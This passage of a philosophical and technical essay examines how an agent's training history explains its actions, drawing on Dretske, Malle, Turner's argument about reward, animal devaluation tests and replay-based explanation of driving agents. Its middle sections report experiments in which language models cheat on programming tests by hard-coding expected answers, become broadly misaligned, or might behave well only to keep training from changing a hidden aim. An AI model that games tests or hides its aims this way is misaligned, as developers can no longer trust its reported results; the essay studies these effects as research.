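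Ludwig also objects that if action explanations cite structuring causes of this kind, as Dretske holds, anyone who asks why a person did something is asking about that person's learning history. Yet even if we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. Ludwig offers this as an intuition and doesn't rest his case on it, but it seems right. If an agent has a reason now, we can cite it without knowing how the agent acquired it. The history can still explain why the agent has the reason.

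Another of Ludwig's objections is that the same belief can lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted them might hit you, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on their other beliefs and desires, so learning can't have connected the belief to just one of these movements. The planning robot has the same flexibility. At J, with an estimated risk of one in three, it values the shortcut at 0 and takes the detour, which is worth 6. If the detour were worth −2, it would take the shortcut with the same estimate. A fall that raised the estimate would explain why the robot values the shortcut at 0, but to explain its choice we would also need the value of the detour.

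Ludwig's deeper objection is about timing. For Dretske, C represents the light only once it has come to cause M, so its representing the light cannot explain how it came to cause M. C came to cause M because it indicated the light during learning. If Ludwig is right, Dretske has not found a role for the content of beliefs, but the events of the learning period still explain the behaviour.

### Trained, copied and hand-written policies

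If only the present policy mattered, the same action by two agents with identical policies would have the same explanation. Suppose an engineer copies the trained robot's table into a new robot that has never moved. At J, both take the detour. Only the original has fallen there, but its fall is a cause of both detours. Without the fall, the original's table, and therefore the copy's, would have favoured the shortcut.

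Suppose a memory fault fills a third robot's table with the same numbers by chance. All three robots behave identically, and the same edit to the table would correct any of them. But if someone had put a non-slip mat at J before trip 5, so that the trip succeeded, the first two robots would now take the shortcut and the third would still take the detour. The three policies are the same but have different causes, so the question "why does J lead to the detour?" has different answers.

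Butlin describes a system that mimics a reinforcement-learning agent in every state but was produced by supervised learning. He says the mimic is not an agent, because the consequences of actions affected its training only through the examples it copied. He also thinks that a perfect replica of a living adult that appeared by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. A directly copied table is harder to classify. It results from reinforcement learning, but the learning happened in another machine, and Butlin's claims are about particular running systems rather than algorithms. We can still trace the copy's table to the fall, whether or not we call the copy an agent. Large language models raise the same issue, since a developer can train one model and run many copies of it.

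A hand-written policy has no training to cite. If an engineer writes the rule "at J, take the detour", the structuring cause is whatever led her to write it, such as hearing about a fall or wanting to keep robots away from a busy door. We ask about the origin of this rule for the same reason that we ask about the garage door. Training is one of several kinds of origin, and for a learned policy it replaces the designer's decision about what to do in each state.

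Butlin reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned Dretske's claim that learning, rather than evolution or design, has to connect internal states to behaviour. A simple reply is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying and says that the learning requirement needs more justification. Learning may well be needed for agency, but a structuring explanation can cite evolution or design just as well.

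### When training is the informative answer

We don't always need to explain an action by its training. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to explanations, which should therefore be clear, truthful, relevant and just long enough to be informative. "It is at J" tells an onlooker nothing new, but it may be all that someone reading an incident report in an office needs, since they may not know where the robot was.

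Training also becomes more important when the policy doesn't record why it ranks one action above another. A person who takes the long way round can usually say what they wanted to avoid. The robot's table ranks the shortcut below the detour, but the shortcut's value of −6.25 could reflect a fall, a collision or a long delay.

Algorithms differ in how much information about consequences they retain. Butlin describes R-Max, which stores estimates of the state that follows each action and the reward in each state. It uses these estimates to calculate several steps ahead, so we can explain its choice by the results it calculated. A Q-learning table contains only the values of actions. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, without representing which state came next. With either of these two methods, we have to look in the training log to find out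 which consequences raised or lowered an action's value.

A surprising action is another reason to look at training. Suppose the building's owner has replaced the slippery floor at J, and the robot still takes the detour. Nothing about the junction now justifies the detour, but the fall explains it. We should still check the state first, since a faulty sensor could produce the same detour.

Finally, the person asking may want to change the behaviour. If the policy is a large neural network with no obvious entry to edit, developers can still change the training data or the rewards and train it again.

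Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues identify a family of methods that explain an agent's decision by linking it to the reward function, the dataset or another part of the agent's design or training. Their own method is for people who have no access to any of these. It estimates from observed behaviour how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, and how likely each next state is. An observer can use these estimates to predict behaviour and to test guesses about the agent's intentions, but could not discover from them that the robot once fell on trip 5.

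### Causal histories of reasons

The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes several ways in which people explain intentional actions. A *reason explanation* cites the beliefs and desires someone acted on, as in "she took the stairs because she wanted some exercise". A *causal history of reason* explanation cites something that led to those reasons, such as the person's upbringing, personality or culture, as in "she took the stairs because she grew up in a family of athletes". This explanation can be correct even if she wasn't thinking about her family when she decided. People can also cite an *enabling factor*, such as her good health, which explains how she managed to climb the stairs rather than why she chose to.

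In 2017, Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued for applying this framework to machines. They expected people to regard most autonomous systems as intentional agents and to explain them much as they explain other people. They argued that explanations that fit this framework would make a system easier to understand and help people judge how far to trust it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who draw on Malle's work, list similar topics for explanations of artificial agents: how an action contributes to an objective, why the objective came to exist, and what helped the agent to achieve it.

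"It fell there in training" resembles a causal history of reason explanation, because it cites a background event that the agent need not represent when it acts. The resemblance is closest for the planning robot, whose estimate that the shortcut is risky works like a reason, and a fall could have contributed to that estimate. The robot with only a table has no comparable reason, so the fall is part of the history of a tendency to act. We can still use Malle's category to describe the role of training in the explanation, but calling it the history of a reason would wrongly suggest that the table contains a reason.

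### How people explain a self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) used 14 short animated driving scenes to test De Graaf and Malle's expectation about how people explain machines. In one scene, a car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

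In the first of two studies by Gyevnar and colleagues, 54 people each watched seven scenes and wrote about what a blue car did. The instructions called it a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and a "car" for the rest. Everyone was told the car's destination and responded to four prompts for each scene. One prompt asked for a description, and the others asked why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the scene had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. The researchers call answers to the last three prompts *teleological* (about purposes), *mechanistic* and *counterfactual*, respectively.

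In the second study, a separate group of 382 people rated 986 of these answers, not including the descriptions. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it on how much they concerned the car's goals, other road users, or the road layout and traffic laws. They also judged whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and Gyevnar and colleagues averaged these three ratings to measure its quality.

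Raters gave higher quality ratings to explanations written for the mechanistic and teleological prompts than to those written for the counterfactual prompt. The estimated effects were small, at 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13), and there was only weak evidence of an effect on trust. The best predictor of both quality and trust was how much raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt the writer had answered. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to", although nobody had asked the writers for purposes.

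This result differs from earlier findings that people prefer counterfactual explanations. Celar and Byrne, for example, had people judge explanations from a program that decided whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may treat a more complex system, such as a self-driving car, as an agent with intentions. The wording of their counterfactual prompt may also have mattered, because they asked people to change the scene, which produces explanations such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also counterfactual, but it conveys a purpose.

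Writers mentioned purposes about as much for a "self-driving car" as for a "car", and raters found the explanations equally good. This supports de Graaf and Malle's view that people apply the same framework to machines. The evidence is stronger for how people write explanations than for how they judge them, because the questions in the second study described the car as self-driving to all participants.

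We cannot tell from the study whether people would value an explanation based on training. The researchers did not ask how the car had learned to drive, and they did not use a rating for whether an explanation mentioned it. In the mechanistic prompt, they asked how the car "was influenced in the scenario", which directed people towards the present situation. The scenes also showed mostly sensible driving, with a clear reason for each manoeuvre. If the car had stopped on an empty road, people might have been more interested in its training. To find out, researchers could add explanations based on training to the set that people rate, and include scenes in which the car makes mistakes.

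The ratings also measured how good an explanation seemed, not whether it accurately described the system that controlled the car. People could be satisfied with "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" whether the policy represented that aim or training had only made stopping more likely in such scenes.

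## Shaped by reward or acting for reward

At K, the robot takes the shortcut because its earlier trips that way earned +10. If they had earned nothing, the shortcut's entry would have stayed at 0, below the detour's 4.5, and the robot would take the detour. The rewards are therefore a policy-based cause of the action. Saying that the robot takes the shortcut *in order to* be rewarded is a different claim, about the robot's goal. It would be true if the robot represented reward as something it could get and took the shortcut because it expected to get it that way.

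Neither claim entails the other. The finished table sends the robot down the shortcut at K even if nobody ever gives it another reward. Conversely, an engineer could write a planner that searches for actions that will raise its score. When first switched on, it would act for reward although no reward had ever shaped it.

When a robot trained by Q-learning chooses between two actions, its program only compares two numbers in a table and picks the higher one. Someone could object that each number is by definition an estimate of future reward, so the robot is picking the action it expects to bring the most reward. But that describes how training arrived at the number. If the owner announced that shortcuts were no longer rewarded, the table would stay the same.

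"Because it was rewarded" can be the wrong explanation even for an action that was rewarded. At J the robot takes the detour because the shortcut was penalized. The detour earned +6 twice, but if both rewards had been 0, its entry would be 0, still above the shortcut's −6.25.

### Turner's argument

Turner, who objects to calling trained networks "agents", argued in 2022 that reward is not in general the goal of the agents it trains. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. His argument is mainly about *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the update is:

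θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the step size, and R is the total reward that followed the action. Moving the parameters in the direction given by the last term increases the probability of action a in state s. R determines how far they move, and a negative R reverses the direction. The policy's input, s, need not contain information about R, so the procedure works whether or not the policy represents reward.

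Suppose a person presses a button that delivers reward whenever a cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations moving the robot's arm at that moment are about rubbish and bins, and Turner thinks the resulting update mostly strengthens those. It could strengthen a drive towards reward only if a thought of reward had already helped to produce the action. If all the rubbish were in a room with blue walls, few people would expect the robot to end up seeking blue walls, even though they were present every time it received reward.

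Later the robot may become capable enough to understand the button. By then it will judge pressing the button by the goals it already has. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again and to collect less rubbish, so a robot that cares about collecting rubbish has a reason not to press it.

Turner considers two replies. One cites theorems showing that methods such as Q-learning eventually find the policy with the most reward. Those theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A real robot that did so would soon wreck itself, and if a robot never presses the button, training can't reinforce pressing it.

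The other reply is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that want reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

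These answers show that training a policy on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. How likely this is depends on what the policy already computes when training begins, and that has changed since 2022.

### Why a capable agent might seek reward anyway

A large language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about tests, grades and reinforcement learning before it is trained with rewards. When it writes a program, the thought "the tests will check this" may already shape its answer, and training can strengthen that thought as easily as any other. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the original argument, and that the question is empirical.

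Variety in training also favours reward as a goal. A drive to finish mazes or to write good sonnets helps in only one kind of task, whereas a drive to score well helps in all of them, so a capable learner might settle on that goal. Turner answers that training reinforces the narrower drives just as regularly in their own tasks. That seems right, but it shows only that they can survive alongside a general drive to score well. The general drive would have an advantage wherever the narrower ones lead to actions that score badly.

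Whether an agent acts for reward also depends on its design. The robot that Nashed and colleagues studied worked out its route from the stated rewards, so it planned to collect the +2 reward for repairs indefinitely. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would take control of its own reward signal.

An agent could also care about reward signals without having them as its goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that for people and animals, reward signals are evidence about something else, *basic value*. He compares them to signals from the retina, which update our estimate of how far away an object is, though the estimate is about the object, not the retina. On this view, an agent that tampered with its own reward signal would be giving itself misleading evidence, like someone who arranges an optical illusion for himself.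 In a standard reinforcement-learning problem, one number is used both to train the agent and to define what it should maximise, which may be why the two roles are easy to confuse. De Font-Reaulx adds that the learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar.

### Several motives behind the same behaviour

The *behavioural selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is compatible with both views. A motivation gains influence over a policy to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce that policy, so motivations that produce the same behaviour throughout training do equally well. A policy could behave well in training because it wants reward, because it wants to finish the task, or because it has some unrelated aim and expects good behaviour to keep training from changing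 that aim. It could also have a collection of narrow habits that together produce the same behaviour.

The model supports Turner's claim that selecting for reward does not specifically favor agents that want reward. It supports his critics equally, since an agent that wants reward would do at least as well in training as the others. To choose between the two views, we need evidence besides the rewards, such as which motivation the policy was closest to having at the start, or how it behaves when the motivations would lead to different actions.

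Three versions of the robot all take the detour at J and would receive +6 for it, so no log of those trips could distinguish them. The first has the table from its training at J. The second plans, estimates the risk of a fall on the shortcut at one in three, and values deliveries and falls as before. The third makes the same calculation but values the score itself, and deliveries matter to it only because they raise the score.

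### Changing an outcome without new training

Psychologists who study animal learning have a test for part of this problem, called *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat some and giving it a drug that makes it feel ill. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. If it presses less than a rat whose pellets have kept their value, its pressing depended on how much it valued the pellets, and psychologists call the behaviour *goal-directed*. If it presses just as much, they call the behaviour a *habit*, although reward trained the rat to press in both cases.

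Similarly, suppose the owner repairs the floor at J so that nobody can slip there, and tells all three robots before their next trip. The robot with the table still takes the detour, because it has no way to use the news. The planners lower their estimate of the risk from one in three to zero. For them the shortcut is now worth 10 and the detour 6, so they switch to the shortcut.

The repair changes how likely a fall is, not how bad it is. Leaving the floor alone and padding the robots, so that a fall is worth 0 instead of −20, would be a closer match to the rat's pellets. The shortcut is then worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.67 to the planners, slightly more than the detour's 6, so they switch again, while the robot that uses the table still takes the detour.

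If the robot with the table kept training after the repair, two successful tries of the shortcut would be enough to make it switch too. An observer who arrived after those tries could mistake the switch for planning. The experimenter stops delivering pellets during the rat's test to avoid the same mistake.

Devaluation can show that an agent acts for an outcome, but the two planners respond to it in the same way. To tell them apart, suppose the owner also installs a button at J that adds 15 to the score and ends the trip without a delivery.

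| Robot | In training at J | Told that the floor is repaired | Also told about the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | detour | detour | detour |
| Plans for safe deliveries | detour | shortcut | shortcut |
| Plans for a high score | detour | shortcut | button |

Only the last robot is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes something close to a devaluation test for a language model, although the researchers were looking for a way to limit *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about an assistant called PRISM-4, which has a mild desire for a high score and loses interest once its score is guaranteed. They also gave it 200 worked examples in which the assistant reasons in this way, finds that its score is not guaranteed,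 and cheats. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct program failed that test and earned nothing, so the model had to write the expected answers directly into its code to get the reward. During this stage, they told the model in the prompt that its desire was unsatisfied. Afterwards, on 10 held-out problems, they told it in the prompt that its score would be 1 whatever it did.

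The model then cheated about 10% of the time. When the researchers left out the worked examples, it cheated about 100% of the time, even though its score was supposedly guaranteed. The same kind of reward had therefore produced one model whose behaviour depended on the stated value of the score and another whose behaviour did not.

These results do not establish that one model cheated for the score and the other from habit. The worked examples included the thought that a satisfied assistant would write the honest program, so the model may have learned to respond to that wording without wanting a score. The model also did not fully take on the motive its designers intended. When the score was not guaranteed, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have scored just as well. The researchers also point out that the worked examples had already raised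 cheating to about 40% before reinforcement learning began, which left less for the model to learn from the rewards.

### Rewarding honest answers and getting more cheating

One experiment shows that rewards can change behaviour in a direction that someone who saw only the rewarded answers would not predict. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that again came with one incorrect test. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. In the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, they told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for an incorrect test. The model wrote such a special case 28% of the time.

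Azarbal and colleagues then sampled ten answers for each problem, selected honest ones, used another language model to filter out any remaining cheats, and checked many of the results by hand, which caught another two or three. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, one of which kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. The other, which they call *re-contextualised* training, removed the instruction, so the model learned to give the same reasoning and honest answer without being told to cheat.

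On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction cheated less than before, as expected. The re-contextualised model cheated significantly more, although every program in its training data was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one of them as incorrect. In one, the model considers working around the incorrect test, then decides to "initially implement the correct logic first". Training on the whole text made this kind of reasoning more probable, and a model that reasons about passing an incorrect test will sometimes go on to write a program that passes it.

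Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs carry traces of its tendencies that only closely related models pick up. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Re-contextualised training raised cheating in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. But every model cheated more after re-contextualised training than after training that kept the instruction in. Subliminal learning therefore does not fully explain the effect, though it may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

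Turner, who suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, regards the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter on the post noted that training on a passage of reasoning clearly makes similar passages more likely, but that it is less clear whether training strengthens the computation inside the network that produced the passage, since the update makes whatever change most easily produces the same words. The experiment supports the claim about passages, but Turner's original argument depends on the claim about computations. Several readers also asked for a version trained on the programs alone, which would show how much of the effect depends on the visible reasoning.

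Azarbal and colleagues found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They describe the training and test problems as coming from the same distribution, but a reader commenting on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* points out that filtering removed every cheating answer from the training set and none from the test set.

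The model's fine-tuning never rewarded cheating, since only honest programs counted as successes. It is therefore false that the model cheated because fine-tuning had rewarded cheating, and the rewards don't support the claim that its goal in cheating was to be rewarded. The training still explains the increase in cheating, because the honest answers came with reasoning about how to cheat.

### The same cheating with and without permission

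In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training language models in reinforcement-learning environments where cheating did earn reward. Learning to cheat also made the models misaligned in other situations. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then shows worse behaviour that its training never included.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt and let the cheating continue. In one version, they asked the model to cheat and said this would help the developers find weaknesses in their training environments. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, substantially reduced the emergent misalignment. Cheating still earned the reward, but it didn't affect the rest of the model's behaviour in the same way when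 the prompt permitted it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Cheating again increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced it. The researchers also tried to protect the model by first training it on synthetic documents, hoping to instil a belief that would have the same effect as the prompt. In behavioural tests the model seemed to have acquired the belief, but the misalignment spread anyway.

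Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, but models trained on the same code did not if users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose. They suggested that permission matters because it changes what the behaviour reveals. A programmer who hides a flaw in someone's code probably means harm, while one who writes flawed code on request does not, and a model may generalise from its own conduct in a similar way.

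A less psychological explanation is that permission leaves training with less to change, because how much a reward changes a policy depends on what the policy was already disposed to do. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on four kinds of flawed data, including programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. If the training prompt asked for such programs, the model later wrote fewer of them under an ordinary prompt. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In most cases, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Similarly, if the shortcut's entry in a Q-learning table is already 10 and a trip earns 10, the error is zero and the entry does not change.

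The permission may also confine the bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, training GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had asked for. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, as the training prompts had. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions. In GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%.

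They found something similar with inoculation prompts. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told it to do so. When they later repeated that prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they bear only indirectly on Anthropic's reinforcement learning, although Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid's group also found context-dependent misalignment.

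### What a record of rewards can show about motives

In the earlier notation, a policy is T(D, R, z), and the inoculation experiments change D while still rewarding the same kind of behaviour. A log of only actions and rewards would not show this difference, or the reasoning that made a model learn to cheat from Azarbal's honest examples. To be useful as evidence about motives, a log has to include the whole state, including the wording of any prompt, and everything the agent produced before its answer.

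A log that complete can still be evidence against some motives. Suppose the button at J had been there throughout training, the robot had pressed it several times for +15, and the finished policy still delivered parcels. It would be hard to maintain that this robot wanted a high score. But if there was no button in training, the log contains no occasion on which wanting deliveries and wanting a high score would have led to different actions, and more trips of the same kind would not help distinguish the two motives.

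A motive, if the agent has one, also belongs to the policy as it is now. A copy of the planner that wants a high score would also want one, even though the copy was never trained. The robot with the table has a full history of rewards, but it is doubtful that the robot wants anything.

Evidence about motives therefore has to come from examining the policy or testing it in new situations. The log is most useful for choosing the tests. It shows which things always occurred together in training, such as a delivered parcel and a higher score, and a good test separates them. It also shows which cues were present when the agent learned the behaviour. Because Dubiński and colleagues knew what the training prompts looked like, they could find the misalignment that standard questions had missed.

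## Tracing one decision to recorded training events

A reward log can show which training event led to a particular choice, though it can't establish what the agent wants. The robot's log for J has five lines, and anyone who has it can redo the arithmetic without the fifth to see what the robot would do if the fall had not affected its table.

### Replaying the log

A *replay counterfactual* is the policy we get by applying the recorded updates again, with some removed or altered and all the others kept. For an agent that uses a table, there are five steps:

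1. Save the table as it stands before training.
2. During training, record every update in order, including the state, the action, the reward, the next state, whether the episode ended, and the step size.
3. Choose the updates to test, and either delete them or change their rewards.
4. Start again from the saved table and apply the edited log from beginning to end.
5. Look up the state in question and compare the action that the new table favours with the original action.

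In the fourth step, we must recompute the term γ max Q(s′, a′) from the new table, because the edit may have changed the value of the next state too. To check that nothing is missing, we can replay the log without any edits, which should reproduce the trained table exactly.

Here are three replays for the robot at J:

| Replay | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | −6.25 | 4.5 | detour |
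| Fall removed | 7.5 | 4.5 | shortcut |
| Fall kept but scored 0 | 3.75 | 4.5 | detour |

The second replay is the but-for test that the fall has already passed. The last replay keeps the trip but scores it 0 instead of −20, as if the robot had lost its parcel and received no penalty. This halves the shortcut's entry from 7.5 to 3.75, which is below the detour's, so the robot still takes the detour. The fall and its penalty are therefore separate candidates for the cause, and only the fall passes the test.

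The penalty still had the larger effect on the numbers. The detour leads the shortcut by 10.75 with the complete log and by 0.75 without the penalty, and it trails by 3 without the trip. The penalty therefore accounts for 10 of the total difference of 13.75. Because of the penalty, the robot would also need two more successful tries of the shortcut, instead of one, to switch back.

Removing any one of the other four trips leaves the robot on the detour. A replay can also handle overdetermination if we test groups of events as well as single ones. Suppose the robot had fallen again on a sixth trip. Removing either fall alone would leave the shortcut at −6.25, so neither passes the but-for test by itself, but removing both would return it to 7.5. The pair is the smallest group whose removal changes the choice, as in Halpern's second forest fire.

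### A driving agent's bad experiences

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) used exact replay to explain the decisions of a simulated car. They trained a Q-learning agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, to follow a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who crossed in 80% of the training episodes. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, such as "left and brake". The agent's state consisted of seven coarse measurements, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to an object ahead.

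The agent earned reward for each metre of progress and another 50 for reaching the goal. Leaving the road cost it 100 and ended the episode. Minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to the pedestrian, cost 1 each. Irfan and colleagues call any logged update that involved such an event a *bad experience*, whatever its total reward. They then compared three versions of the table:

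- FULL applies every update and reproduces the trained table.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties. If the car left the road, the episode still ends there.

Training had six stages, each of which began with the table from the stage before. The replays altered one stage at a time. Irfan and colleagues tested each version from 40 starting positions that they had not used in training, and counted how often the car reached the goal:

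| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task the agent depended completely on its bad experiences, but in three of the earlier stages they made almost no difference. The full-task result also needs some caution, because altering so many updates might damage a policy whatever they contained. The replay covered the last 1,200 episodes of that stage, in which 75,614 of the 344,627 updates, more than a fifth, were bad experiences. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the same number of ordinary updates, which they would have to do to rule out this explanation.

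In the loop and pedestrian stages, the car did worse under NEUTRALIZE, which keeps bad experiences but removes their penalties, than under SKIP, which removes the experiences altogether. This happened even though removing only the penalties may seem the smaller change. An action that takes the car towards a pedestrian also earns reward for progress. NEUTRALIZE still counts that reward, so the action can become the preferred one, whereas SKIP ignores the attempt. From one starting position, the car stopped for the pedestrian under FULL but hit them under NEUTRALIZE.

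Penalties do not always matter this much. Irfan and colleagues also replayed the training of agents in six small test problems, with one training run for each. In CliffWalking, an agent has to get past a cliff, and a fall sends it back to the start. The trained agent's entry for stepping over the edge was −109.17. Under SKIP, this entry kept its initial value of 0, which was higher than the entries for the alternatives, so the agent kept walking off the cliff until it ran out of time. Under NEUTRALIZE, the agent avoided the cliff, because being sent back to the start was bad enough without the penalty. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, so there was no penalty to remove. Deleting the falls still changed the agent's action in one state and lowered its success rate over 200 runs from 11.0% to 7.5%.

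Deleting a bad experience, unlike replacing it with a good one, therefore leaves the agent with less data about the action, so its choice may depend on the action's initial value in the table. When we removed the robot's fall, the shortcut's entry still reflected two successful trips. If the fall had been the robot's only trip that way, removing it would have left the entry at its initial value of 0, and the robot would have kept taking the detour.

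### From a whole policy to a single choice

To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues took the 143 cases in which FULL reached the goal from a starting position and SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. In 140 of them, FULL would have acted differently from the failing policy at some point in its last ten decisions, which cover two seconds. They selected the last such point in each case. Many of these had the same state, stage and failing policy, which left 47 distinct decisions. For each one, they asked why FULL would choose its own action, A, rather than the failing policy's action, B.

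They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they could remove to change FULL's choice. Where the failing policy was NEUTRALIZE, they removed only the penalties. They considered only bad experiences from the state in question and the states that A and B lead to, so a smaller group could exist elsewhere in the log. The search succeeded for all 47 decisions, and FULL switched to B in 46 of them. A single bad experience was enough for 25 of the decisions.

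Some set of bad experiences was certain to have this effect, because B is the action the agent chooses when the replay removes all of that stage's bad experiences, or all of their penalties. But we could not have known in advance how few experiences the change would require. In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were earlier attempts at B in the same state that had ended with the car touching the edge of the lane, entering the oncoming lane or leaving the road. In another 15, the experiences had happened in the state that B leads to, and they affected the choice through the γ term.

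In one example, the car approaches a junction where FULL would steer left and brake. SKIP drives straight on with the throttle open and soon leaves the road. The search found one bad experience, from training episode 435, in which the agent had done the same in this state and left the road. With this experience in the log, the value of steering left and braking is 6.14 higher than the value of going straight. If we remove the experience, going straight is better by 1.49. If we keep the experience and remove only its penalty, steering left and braking is still better by 0.48.

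As with the robot, the event was necessary for the choice but the penalty was not. The penalty still added 5.66 to the difference in value, while the rest of the experience added only 1.97, through its ordinary reward and the end of the episode.

Irfan and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, and FULL's choice never changed. A table passes this test fairly easily, because most entries have little or no effect on the two being compared. The second, more demanding control used the 26 decisions for which the log also contained ordinary, unpenalised attempts at B in the same state. Removing those attempts changed FULL's choice in 6 cases, so some of the decisions depended on ordinary experiences as well as bad ones.

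They also tested whether the explained decisions affected the drive. They let a failing policy drive until the explained decision, then gave control to FULL. In 3 of 9 valid runs, FULL recovered and reached the goal. When they repeated these runs using FULL without the explaining experiences, it failed all nine times, in the same way as the original failing policy. In the other six runs, FULL took over when the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, too late to recover.

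The handover was necessary because FULL rarely gets into these situations by itself. It passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases. Most of the explanations are therefore about what the trained agent would do in a state it did not reach by its own driving. A developer could use the same search to explain a choice the agent actually made by supplying their own foil.

Several choices were also very close. On the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was only 0.009, so a small edit could often reverse their order. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the agent settled by a fixed ordering of its actions. In five decisions, the agent had never tried action A in that state during the stage, so the entry for A was not based on recent experience. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, and another run might produce different explanations.

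Their results are exact only for a fixed log, because the replay keeps all later experiences as they were. If the agent had not left the road in episode 435, it might have explored differently afterwards, and the rule-based teacher that sometimes took over during training might have intervened at other times. Exactness also depends on the agent having a table of separate states and actions. In a neural network, one update can affect the values of many states, so Irfan and colleagues expect to need estimates there and suggest checking them against exact results from tables.

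### Influential transitions in hospital records

Researchers were removing data to see what depended on it well before *D'BEAST*. Statisticians had long tested estimates this way, and *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital might do this before using a program to recommend treatments, because trying an unproven policy on patients could harm them.

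A *transition* is one step in the data, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Gottesman and colleagues define its influence as the change in the policy's estimated value when they remove it:

influence of transition j = estimate without j − estimate with all the data

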